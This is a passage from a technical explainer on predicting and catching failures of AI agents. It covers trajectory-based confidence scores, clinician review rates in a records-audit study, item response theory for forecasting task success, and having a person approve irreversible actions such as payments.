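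The two abilities call for different responses. If an agent recognises a task it fails nine times out of ten, restarting will rarely help, and the operator should send the task to a person or a stronger agent. If the agent recognises a bad attempt at a task it can usually do, restarting uses fewer resources than handing the task over.

### Scoring the finished trajectory

An operator can also train a separate error predictor on complete trajectories. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) summarises the token probabilities of a trajectory in 48 numbers, including how confidence changes between steps, how much it varies within a step, its level at the first and last steps, and the number of steps. A logistic regression converts these numbers into a probability of success. It was more reliable than neural networks when only 100 to 400 labelled trajectories were available,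 which matters because every label requires running an agent.

The table compares the version that keeps only the most useful of the 48 numbers with simpler scores.

| Test | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, last-step token probability | AUROC, trajectory model | Calibration error, stated confidence | Calibration error, trajectory model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
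| GPQA | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.03 |

Calibration improves much more than ranking. A constant estimate can also be well calibrated, so the modest AUROC of 0.64 on Humanity's Last Exam is more informative than the calibration gain. Li and colleagues tested newer models on questions from the same exam and found AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.86 for final stated confidence. An operator should therefore check how well the agent's own final confidence predicts errors before training a separate predictor.

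Transfer to other tasks can also damage calibration more than ranking. A model trained on the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro ranked trajectories on Humanity's Last Exam as well as one trained on that exam, but its calibration error was 0.50 instead of 0.03. New labels and a new threshold could fix that. When a model trained on SimpleQA was applied to GPQA, its ranking got worse too, with AUROC falling from 0.71 to 0.63. Zhang and colleagues also trained one model on seven tests and applied it to an eighth, GAIA, which requires planning and tool use. It had a slightly lower calibration error than a model trained on GAIA (0.12 against 0.14) but also a lower AUROC (0.65 against 0.69).

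Agents with nearly the same accuracy can need very different amounts of review. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 agents on 750 audits of patient records, with a rule that either accepted a finished audit or sent it to a clinician. GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. Showing that the combined system met a target of 76% required clinicians to review 39.2% of audits with GPT-5.4 and 29.6% with Sonnet 5. An operator choosing by accuracy alone would pick GPT-5.4, even though it required about a third more review.

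Rules of this kind are easy to test, because the operator can replay saved trajectories with any threshold. But a rule that interrupts the agent changes everything that happens afterwards. Chatrath and colleagues point out that the operator therefore has to run or simulate the agent again for each candidate rule.

### Predicting success before the agent starts

A prediction made before the first step can save the cost of the whole trajectory. *Agent Psychometrics* applies item response theory, a method from educational testing, to coding agents. In its simplest form, the theory gives every agent an ability and every task a difficulty on the same scale:

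P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

*Agent Psychometrics* predicts an agent's chance of completing a task from the agent's ability and the task's difficulty. For example, an agent with an ability of 1.2 has a 73% chance of completing a task with a difficulty of 0.2 and a 31% chance of completing one with a difficulty of 2.0. The paper estimates difficulty from the text of the task, the surrounding code, the solution and the tests. It also divides an agent's ability into a part for the language model and a part for the scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and instructions. An operator could then estimate the performance of a new combination of a known model and a known scaffold without running it. The paper reports accurate predictions for such combinations and for new benchmarks.

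The method is mainly for benchmark designers, who already have the solutions and tests. For a live request, the solution doesn't exist yet and there may be no tests, so an operator would have to measure how well the method works with the remaining information. Like any assessor, it can be used to identify hard tasks but not to predict which attempt at a task will fail.

### Actions that can't be undone

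A reliable score at the end is enough when the agent has only read web pages, since the operator can discard the answer and try again. It comes too late if the agent has already sent an email, deleted a database or paid an invoice. Early scores predicted failure better on coding tasks, where actions do change things, than on research tasks. But halfway through a coding task their AUROC was 0.66 to 0.78, so an operator who relied on them would still miss many failures or stop many good attempts.

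Lin and colleagues argue that the probability of failure isn't sufficient to decide when to intervene. Opening the wrong file and emailing the wrong person may follow from equally doubtful trajectories, but only the first is easy to reverse. They define the advantage of an intervention as:

expected value if someone intervenes now − expected value if the agent continues

The decision therefore depends on the next action as well as on the error score. Suppose the agent is about to make a payment that would cost $5,000 if wrong, and a check costs $4 and catches every mistake. The check is worthwhile if the chance of a mistake is above 0.08%. None of the early signals described here comes close to showing that the chance is below 0.08%, so a person should check every such payment before the agent makes it, however confident the agent is.

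The operator can also have the agent postpone irreversible actions. The agent can draft the emails, edit a copy of the files and list the payments. The system can then score the finished work, when the signal is stronger, before carrying any of it out. Actions can't be postponed when later steps depend on a real reply or a completed payment, so those actions need approval one at a time.
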